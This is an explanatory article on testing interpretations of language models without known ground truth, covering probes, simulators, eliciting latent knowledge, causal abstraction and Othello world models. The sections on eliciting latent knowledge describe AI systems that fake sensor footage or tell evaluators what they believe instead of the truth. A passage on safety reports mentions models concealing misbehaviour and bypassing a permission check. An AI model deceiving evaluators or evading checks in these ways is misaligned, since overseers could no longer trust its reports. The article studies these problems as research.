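# Testing interpretations of language models when the true state is unknown

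## What is missing when a language model reads open-ended text

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network represents and why it produces its outputs. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, this work usually starts from the numbers a model computes as it turns its input into the next word. Anyone who runs the model can record all of these numbers, but it is harder to work out what they mean and to check whether an interpretation is correct. Researchers can look up the correct answer in a few settings, but not in most of the settings where people use language models.

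### A key, a drawer and a bag

A language model might be given this four-sentence story: "Ana puts the key in the drawer. Ben makes tea. Ana moves the key to the bag. Ben closes the drawer." The model processes the story one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer and position it computes an activation, a vector of typically thousands of numbers. Later positions draw on earlier ones, so the activation at the last full stop can in principle encode anything the story has established.

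A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, here the place of the key, from a model's activations. The simplest probe is linear. It has a learned vector $w_c$ and constant $b_c$ for each possible place $c$, computes $w_c \cdot h + b_c$ from the activation $h$, and returns the place with the highest total. The researcher trains the probe by adjusting $w_c$ and $b_c$ on many stories with known answers. The probe receives only $h$, not the story. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

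A simulator can supply the answers for training and scoring the probe. The simulator is a short program that keeps a table of where everything is, carries out a move, updates the table and prints a sentence describing the move. After the third sentence, the table entry for the key is "bag". The table holds the environment state, which is the set of facts that are true in the story's world. It serves as an oracle, a source that gives the true environment state on request. Scoring then only requires running the probe after each sentence of thousands of new stories and counting how often its output matches the table entry.

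*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) tested how well the locations of objects in a story can be decoded from a language model's activations. The stories came from bAbI, a set of machine-written reading tests in which people walk between rooms and carry things. A simulator labelled the location of every object after every sentence, which gave 168,648 labels across the 1,200 test stories. A linear probe on middle-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with public weights, got 42.0% of them right. A much more elaborate decoder got 98.1% right. It predicted separately where each person was and who held each object, and let those predictions persist or change from one sentence to the next. It then applied a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is and a dropped object stays where it was dropped.

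Liu then gave the same decoder the input embeddings of the current sentence, the vectors that represent its words before the model processes them, and it scored 98.5%. The decoder could evidently do all the tracking by itself, and Liu concludes that high accuracy does not prove that the language model maintains the state internally. The question about Qwen therefore remained open despite a near-perfect score against a perfect oracle.

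Liu's control is closely related to the text-only baseline, a predictor that is given the same text as an interpretability tool but not the model's activations. In the key example, the baseline could be a second language model that answers the question from the four sentences, or a rule that returns the last place to which somebody moved the key. If the probe does no better than the baseline, it may have picked up only the story. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested tools that put activations into words, and on one group of tasks a baseline given only the input text matched or beat them.

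Open-ended text comes without a simulator that records the true state. A user might tell a chatbot that a key is missing, that it was probably in the drawer, but that a sister tidied up yesterday and puts everything in her bag. A probe can still read the model's activations and return "drawer" or "bag", but there is nothing to check its output against, because the message was not generated from a table of locations and the user does not know where the key is. Annotators could only label what they infer from the message, which is another reading of the text. There is also no fixed list of possible answers, since the simulator had two places and a flat has hundreds. The key does have a definite location, but whether a user is joking, or whether an innocent-looking request is a cover for something else, is not defined precisely enough for a program to record.

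### Three things that may be unknown

What is missing is usually called "ground truth", a term that covers three different things. The environment state is where the key is. The model's belief is where the model internally represents the key as being. The cause of behaviour is the feature of the input, or of the internal computation, without which the model would have acted differently. In the easy case all three match. The key is in the bag, the model represents it as being there, and the model answers "bag" because of that representation.

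Suppose instead that the third sentence is "Ana moves it to the bag", and the model wrongly takes "it" to be the tea. The simulator moved the key, so the environment state is "bag", but the model's belief is "drawer". A probe that reads the belief correctly returns "drawer" and is scored as wrong, while a probe that merely reacts to the word "bag" returns "bag" and is scored as right. The scoring therefore favours the probe that misdescribes the model. Removing the misread stories doesn't fix this, because in the remaining stories "where the key is" and "where the model takes the key to be" have the same label, so training doesn't determine which of them the probe learns. The theoretical problem of eliciting latent knowledge starts from this ambiguity.

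Probes for truth have a similar problem. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss probes that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They had learned something that matched truth only on sentences of the original kind. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore say that to count as a belief, a representation should be accurate and coherent, work the same way across subjects, and play a part in producing the output. They test accuracy only on questions the model can be expected to get right, which excludes most of the questions people would like to ask it.

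Whether a language model has beliefs in any full sense is disputed. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a person can learn a fact from a model's internal states even if the model doesn't know that fact. For example, we can learn a tree's age from its rings, though the tree doesn't know its age. Here, "belief" means only what the model internally represents as being the case, but even that requires more than a probe being able to extract the information.

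The model can also be right for the wrong reason. It might answer "bag" because keys appear in bags more often than in drawers in its training text. The answer would then match the environment state even though Ana's move did not affect it. To detect this, a researcher needs an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the input or the activations made to see what changes downstream. The researcher can rewrite the third sentence so that Ana moves the key to a flowerpot, then ask again. If the answer is still "bag", the third sentence did not determine it. The researcher can also intervene inside the network by copying an activation from the flowerpot run into the bag run and checking whether the answer changes to "flowerpot".

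Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write the measurement as a difference, $g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$. Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, such as the probability of "bag", and $x \setminus S_j$ is the input after a change to its part $S_j$. They distinguish the features that determine the correct label from the features that influence the model's prediction, and treat each as a separate ground truth. An explanation of the model has to report the features that influence the prediction, even where the model relies on something spurious. Their data are images, tables and time series, but the distinction also applies to text. They use synthetic data because removing a part from natural data may leave an input unlike anything the model normally gets. A simulator can write the key story without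 its third sentence, but a real conversation with a sentence cut out may no longer make sense, and the change in the output may reflect that.

Knowing what the model believes does not establish what caused its answer either. The model might represent the key as being in the bag, at a position where a probe easily finds it, and still produce its answer by the shortcut. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which probes recovered properties that a network had inherited from its input embeddings but did not use.

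In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts in which somebody puts objects into seven numbered boxes, takes them out or moves them around. Each text ends by asking what one box contains. In the model CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word of the question could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in that box (guessing gives about 50%). Probes for the location of every object, regardless of which box the question named, stayed below 30% (guessing gives roughly 12%). The models seem to keep no running record of the boxes and instead gather the relevant mentions once the question arrives. They handle removals by attaching a tag that suppresses the removed object globally. This mechanism is fragile, and Tang and colleagues used it to predict errors that the models then made. Someone who checked only the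 correct answers would have concluded that the models were tracking the objects. The result may also bear on the 42% of Liu's linear probe, because nobody has asked about the object yet at the end of an ordinary sentence, although the two studies used different models.

In reports on deployed models, claims about what a model believed are easily mistaken for claims about what caused its behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three tools that read activations helped an AI agent predict if a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. With each tool, the agent predicted no better than it did from the transcript alone. In the accompanying blog post, they discuss the safety reports that developers publish with new models, which contain statements about belief such as "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior".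 Another such statement is that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it not viewed the bypass as legitimate, which is a claim about cause and needs an intervention to test.

### How researchers have stated the difficulty

A 2022 forum post on the "ground truth problem" notes that the truth about a model is, in a sense, fully available, because the architecture and learned parameters determine everything the model does, but people cannot read them. At the other extreme, anyone can read a sentence like "this model classifies cats", but it explains very little. Useful interpretations lie somewhere between, and they are hard to check. One method may indicate that a cat classifier relies on ears and whiskers, and another that it relies on eyes and tails. Sanity checks can eliminate a broken method,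 but they cannot choose between two that pass. People often pick the interpretation that looks more sensible, which tests their own expectations more than the model. The post suggests scoring methods on a model so small that someone understands it completely. If the model only adds up its inputs, for example, each input contributes exactly its own value, so a method that returns anything else is wrong and the error can be located.

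In the comments under the post, one reader proposed that an interpretation should give the conditions under which the model's answers are right (for the classifier, that all cats and only cats have such ears and whiskers), but conceded that many sets of conditions would meet this requirement. Another reader doubted that success in toy environments would carry over to real-world structures, and thought the missing labels were only part of the problem. Checking a claim that some numbers in a network represent a car also requires an exact definition of a car, whereas toy problems like modular addition come with exact definitions of everything in them. This is probably the deeper objection, because no amount of labelling would resolve it.

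Surveys from 2025 describe the same gap. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that a probe needs labels and that it establishes only a correlation, which does not show that the model uses the property. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang et al., 2025) notes that open-ended tasks such as dialogue and summarization are difficult because several explanations may be valid at once. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics among the field's main problems, along with the risk that an explanation is a story people have imposed on the model.

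Much of this literature is about whether an explanation is "faithful", meaning that it correctly describes the model. Human labels mostly measure whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it sounds reasonable to its audience. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a benchmark on which annotators highlight the words that could justify their own decisions about a text, so that researchers can compare a model's highlighted words with theirs. For explanations in free sentences, the survey finds no ground truth to compare with. Plausible results are also easy to get, even from a model that has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film-review sentences through a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, and a simple probe on its activations could still tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. They recommend comparing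 every finding with the same method's output on a randomized network, and call even that a very low bar.

### What researchers check instead

Without the answer itself, researchers score interpretations against a proxy, a checkable stand-in. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, judges a proxy by whether success on it would convince a researcher of progress towards the real goal. The team warns against optimizing for it too hard. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. The main proxies stand in for different unknowns:

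- A game engine's or simulator's record, as in work on the board game Othello, gives the environment state.
- The invented facts behind a text that somebody wrote to order also give the environment state.
- A secret or habit that researchers trained into a model stands in for the cause of behaviour or, where the secret is a piece of knowledge, for the model's belief.
- The measured effect of changing a prompt or an activation stands in for the cause of behaviour.
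- Labels from another language model stand in for the environment state, as far as the text reveals it.
- Consistency between related answers (the key is in the bag, so it is not in the drawer) stands in for the model's belief.

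## What theory says can be learned without the true state

Each of these proxies gives correct answers for only some cases. A researcher who trains a probe on simulated stories, or a model on questions that people can check, has to assume that what the probe or model learned carries over to cases that nobody can check. Theorists have tried to work out when that assumption is safe. Much of this work goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which asks how to train an AI system to report information that it has and its trainers lack.

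### A diamond that only appears to be safe

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices. At its core, a predictor takes in footage from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will record next. People rate how good the predicted footage looks, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the actions with the highest predicted rating. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters judge only the footage. The search may therefore choose actions that replace the diamond with a fake, or that make the camera show a safe diamond whatever is in the room. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere. This representation is the latent knowledge that the researchers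 want to elicit.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, then rely on it in scenes where people are unsure.

To work out what a reporter might learn this way, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human raters both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a graph of variables whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. A reasoner can use it to compute the probability of each value of an unseen variable from the values of the seen ones. The two nets can contain different variables. A person's net may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's net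 has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

Two different reporters would do well in training. A direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and names the human category that the point falls into. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and outputs what a person who saw them would conclude. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a good fake and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

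The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training scenes, because people's conclusions about those scenes are correct. They therefore get the same loss (the error that training minimizes), and it isn't obvious which of them training would produce. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't. The probe for the key's location had much the same problem on stories that the model read correctly.

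Better data helps only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider letting one person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. The operator knows which of a hundred software vulnerabilities the attack used, even if an observer might not think of it. But a reporter could match these labels by simulating an observer who checks all hundred, and it would still miss an attack that exploits physics unknown to people. AI assistants could extend what people know, but the predictor may learn things in training that no assistant could explain with comparable resources. In the worst case, the most accurate model of the world has no variable that corresponds to "diamond", which they call an ontology mismatch.

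These arguments come from a deliberately harsh game in which one player proposes a training method and the other defeats it by describing any conceivable case where it fails. A defeat shows that the method is not guaranteed to work, which is much weaker than showing that it would usually fail. At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

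### The weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that formalizes this ambiguity in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with added decision and utility variables. Chance variables describe the world, the decision variable $D$ is what the AI system does, and the utility variable $U$ is the reward it gets. An arrow from a variable into $D$ means that the system has that variable's value available when it decides.

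Their main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind ($M_1$, $M_2$, $M_3$) and a question $Q$, and its answer is the decision $D$. Whether the sun was shining, $Y$, influences the measurements, but nobody measures it. In the diagram, variables with arrows into $D$ are observable for the system, and all others are latent for it. The developers see the same weather reports, so sunshine is latent for them too. They can't reward an answer for matching a fact they don't have, so the diagram can't have an arrow from $Y$ to the reward $U$. Eliciting latent knowledge concerns variables that are latent for the people who ask, whether or not the AI system can observe them.

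Conditions can change after training. The reports might come from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". The formalism treats each such change as an intervention that replaces some of the diagram's probabilities. An agent assigns a policy (a rule for answering) to every possible change, and it is robustly capable if each policy has the highest expected utility under its change. If another station checks the answers, a robustly capable weather reporter stops repeating "no wind" once it learns that the gauge has jammed, and instead relies on the other measurements or on how windy the place usually is.

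Truthfulness and honesty have separate definitions. An answer $D = y$ is truthful if $Y = y$ in the world. It is honest if $y$ is the value that the agent itself considers most probable:

$$P_A(y \mid o) = \max_{v} P_A(v \mid o)$$

Here $o$ is the information the agent observes, $v$ ranges over the possible values of $Y$, and $P_A$ is the probability that the agent's model of the world assigns to each value. Truthfulness therefore depends on the state of the environment, while honesty depends on what the agent believes. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy and repeats one of their rare wrong calls is honest but not truthful.

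Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations determine the answer, and the agent is capable enough, then its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof uses an earlier result that an agent close to optimal under every change of conditions must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. Developers could then get honesty from such an agent by rewarding true answers, but only if they can recognize them, and for latent variables they often can't.

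### How the impossibility proof works

The theorem includes an evaluator $E$, a person or mechanism that forms a best guess about the right answer and gives a reward when $D$ matches that guess. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes one under some other condition. Then a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator, an agent that says what the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest agent.

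The jammed wind gauge can illustrate the proof. The question is now about the actual wind, which is latent, and the evaluator sees only the station's report.

1. Take two possible goals. One gives a reward of 1 for the most probable value of the actual wind, given what the agent observes. The other gives a reward of 1 when $D = E$. While the gauge works, the evaluator's verdict is the most probable value, so the same answers are optimal for both goals.
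2. After the gauge jams, the report shows "no wind" and the evaluator accepts it. An agent that knows about the fault, at a station where it is usually windy, considers "windy" more probable. The two goals now reward different answers.
3. Some possible agent pursues the second goal, agreement with the evaluator, optimally under all conditions. By step 1, it also answers optimally for the first goal throughout training, and so it counts as robustly capable there.
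4. A strategy that may return any agent with optimal training behaviour may return this one. When the gauge jams, it believes "windy" and answers "no wind".

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels of whether code is correct. All the training labels are right, but the agent later encounters code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find.

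If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because training rewards answers that repeat those mistakes.

The main theorem depends heavily on the term "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Training that scores only behaviour can't distinguish two agents that behave identically on the training data. A real training procedure may still be more likely to produce one of them, possibly the honest one. The theorem gives no probabilities, so it rules out only a guarantee of honesty. It also assumes that the evaluator errs under some condition, which is easy to accept for human evaluators.

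Several other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, so dropping them would hardly help. The agent and the developers share one set of variables, each question refers unambiguously to one of them, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The proof formalizes an argument that Christiano and colleagues had already made informally. Its main contribution is to show that a solution has to change the indifference.

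### Using the model's internals to break the tie

The natural way to change it is to look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a source of training feedback, and their theorem does not exclude this, because two agents with identical answers can compute them differently. Christiano and colleagues had also concluded that information beyond behaviour seems necessary. They looked for structural properties that would let training penalize the human simulator, and found a possible failure for each one:

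- **Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor thinks in terms of fields and atoms, even "how many people are in the room" may need a very long entry.
- **Computation time.** The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. With a large enough predictor, however, looking up the relevant variables could take longer than simulating a person.
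- **Reliance on late results.** The predictor computes its footage last, so a reporter that waits for the footage is suspicious. But a careful thief might disable the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody will notice. That people will see nothing wrong is then settled before the theft is, and a reporter can stop there and answer that the diamond is safe.

They also considered penalizing answers that are inconsistent across inputs, but thought a bad reporter could probably learn to look consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can exploit this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick an arbitrary story that fits the footage. Its answers then vary with the state without describing it.

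This last failure matters for interpretability in general, since a method can depend on the activations and still not report what they represent. When a method reads a model's internals, we need to know whether the evidence singles out one explanation of them, which statisticians call identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. Without identifiability, no amount of data can decide between hypotheses, as Méloux and colleagues point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

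### One small network, tens of thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested identifiability on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers asked which combination their network used and which neurons carried it out.

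One common strategy for interpreting a network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when everything else is removed, and then interpret its neurons. An XOR network tested this way contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 interpretations in which every neuron acted as a logic gate consistent with its activations.

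The other strategy begins with a candidate algorithm and searches for neurons that carry its intermediate results. The test is an interchange intervention, like copying an activation from the flowerpot run into the bag run. The researcher replaces the chosen neurons' activations with those from a different input, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the outputs agree. Méloux and Portet's team tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

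Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, although the search skipped the densest circuits and so undercounted. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

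Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or control the output can use any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations with different basic entities and identical predictions. But showing that a model reached its answer by one route and not another requires ruling out the alternatives. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should make an explanation false. These results all come from toy networks on toy tasks. Language models may have fewer competing explanations, but nobody has shown that they do.

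### When the map does the work

The XOR search assigned algorithm variables to groups of neurons. Language models often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers usually learn an alignment map instead. This is a reversible transformation of the activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's variables. Researchers swap values in the new coordinates and then transform back. If the network's outputs keep matching the algorithm's, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description of what it computes. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to rotations of the activation space, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

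Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, so the test cannot distinguish between those algorithms. The proof assumes a countable set of possible inputs, which holds for text, and enough layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that some activation in each layer can produce each possible output. Roughly, the map can then recover the whole input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, much as Liu's elaborate decoder could track the objects in a story from the words alone.

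Such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order in the second sentence as in the first. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. In the largest model tested, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. The score of a linear map rose roughly along with the model's ability to do the task.

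That makes linear maps look more trustworthy, and Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. But linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Some information in networks also seems to be non-linear, and a linear map would miss it. A better check was to test the flexible map on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training data, which made its score drop sharply. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but such a map may fit only the inputs used to find it. A researcher can therefore learn a good deal by testing a map on new material and on a network with random weights.

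### Stating what a result leaves undecided

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) respond to these results in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They expect the ambiguity to remain, and ask researchers to state three things with every claim: the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question; the class of interventions used to measure it; and the equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

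The choice of estimand depends on the kind of claim. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels, and apply it to a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
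| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | It does so under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works against new ways of tricking the model |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked on that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

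Overwriting a group of neurons may change a model's output even though the model would behave the same without them, because another pathway can take over. Papers often call such a group "the circuit" for a behaviour, which claims more than the experiment established. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They had to infer each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely, so the figure reflects ambiguous wording at least as much as error.

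The key story can illustrate the three statements. The estimand could be the average change in the probability of "bag" when a researcher replaces the activation at the last full stop with one from the flowerpot version. The interventions are swaps between stories from the same simulator. If the key is the only object that moves in these stories, the equivalence class contains at least two explanations: the activation may hold the location of the key, or the location of whatever somebody moved last. More stories of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, so the researcher would need different ones, such as stories in which Ben moves the tea after Ana moves the key.

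Joshi and colleagues make the same point with two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. Looking at or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover them as separate variables. Mathematical results describe how much independent variation is enough. One covers a type of sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at a time. When trained on pairs of texts that differ in sufficiently varied ways, it provably recovers the underlying concepts, up to their order and scale. The guarantee holds only if the data vary as the theorem assumes.

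Joshi and colleagues argue that these problems also affect Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach, which judges interpretability by success on proxy tasks. They say that such success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal, and they cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features that stopped working when the data changed. Their argument seems right for safety claims about situations that nobody has tested, but less pressing for a tool used only on the kind of data it was tested on. How much ambiguity is tolerable also depends on the task. Steering a model may require identifying only the group of dimensions that a concept occupies, whereas editing a single fact requires separating it from neighbouring facts.

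Researchers need new variation in the data to narrow an equivalence class of explanations, even after they have identified it. With a simulator, they can generate stories for which the remaining explanations lead to different predictions. For a real user's message about a missing key, they have to think of the rival explanations and write versions of the message that separate them, and the model may not treat those versions as ordinary text.

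## Games and simulators where every state is recorded

In a board game, researchers can generate as many different games as the rules allow, and a program can compute the true state after every move. Most of this work uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play on. A game's transcript lists only the squares played.

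### A board the model never sees

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each playable square, and it was given no information about the rules, the board or which squares are neighbours. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games. In new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second version's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

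For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to tell from the activations whether the square was empty, black or white. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with nearly 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one extra layer, which can learn non-linear patterns, got down to 1.7% on the model trained on random games, but stayed at about 25% on the random network.

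The next step was to edit the represented board and see whether the model's moves changed to match:

1. The researchers gave the model part of a game and picked one square, for example one with a white disc that they wanted to turn black.
2. They adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there.
3. Later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves and partly undo the change, so the researchers repeated the edit in every following layer.
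4. A program worked out the legal moves on the edited board. If there were ten, the researchers compared them with the model's ten most probable moves and counted each missing or extra move as an error.

Across 1,000 cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy, because the edits changed the model's behaviour in line with the rules of Othello, even in positions it can't have encountered in training.

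### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, the accuracy of linear probes on the same network rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got 99.5% with the same relabelling.

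The two codings contain the same information if you know whose turn it is, but the conversion between them is not linear. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. This is an XOR, which a linear probe cannot compute from its two inputs. "Mine" and "yours" are the natural categories because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues saw this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. The recorded board states were correct, but a researcher who stopped at 75% accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the model represented the board only roughly.

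With the new labels, vector addition was enough to edit the board. Adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations turned an opponent's disc into the player's own and left an average of 0.10 errors.

The model's internal representation of the board still doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the board representation still worked in late positions, which suggests that the model uses several mechanisms at once. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* objects to the term "world model" for this reason. It argues that the experiments establish a linear representation of the board that influences moves, but don't rule out a collection of rules of thumb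 that correlate with the board.

Later studies have looked at how the model updates the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 analysis in which Lin and colleagues found a neuron that fires after a capturing move and flips the captured discs in the model's representation. Cao and colleagues fed the model games that contained illegal moves. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move had broken. Another detector used only the distance between the activations at successive moves, so it needed no labels and no oracle to train it. It is too weak to use as an alarm, since it ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

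### Checking whether the probe did the work

A probe that gets 98% of squares right may itself have learned to work out the board from information about past moves, much as Liu's decoder tracked objects in stories. Li and colleagues addressed this by comparing the trained network with a random one. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) had proposed a different check, which keeps the same network but changes the probe's labels.

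Their example was a probe that identifies parts of speech. The control task gives every distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it fixed, so that "key" might always count as an adverb. The language model can't have learned these labels from its training text, so a probe that predicts them well has presumably memorized them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

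If a probe scored 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, its selectivity would be 5 points. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is that low, researchers can't tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something incidental. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as non-linear ones and were more selective.

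The check assumes that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels, which is doubtful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts the property by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests had indicated that it learned little by itself. One likely reason for the high control score is that the random labels depend on the word, and activations usually identify the word the model is processing.

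Researchers now design control labels around the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would help when copied into a run where the model answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control.

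A simulator permits a stricter test because researchers can change the rules of the simulated world. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, together with the grid before and after each program. The training text never included the states in between, so they trained a probe to predict those states from the model's activations. They trained a second probe on the states that the same programs would produce if the commands had other effects. If the second probe does worse even though the alternative rules are at least as easy for a probe to learn, the difference must come from the language model, which learned only the original rules. Jin and Rinard concluded that their model had learned to represent the intermediate states.

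### Scoring sparse autoencoders on a board

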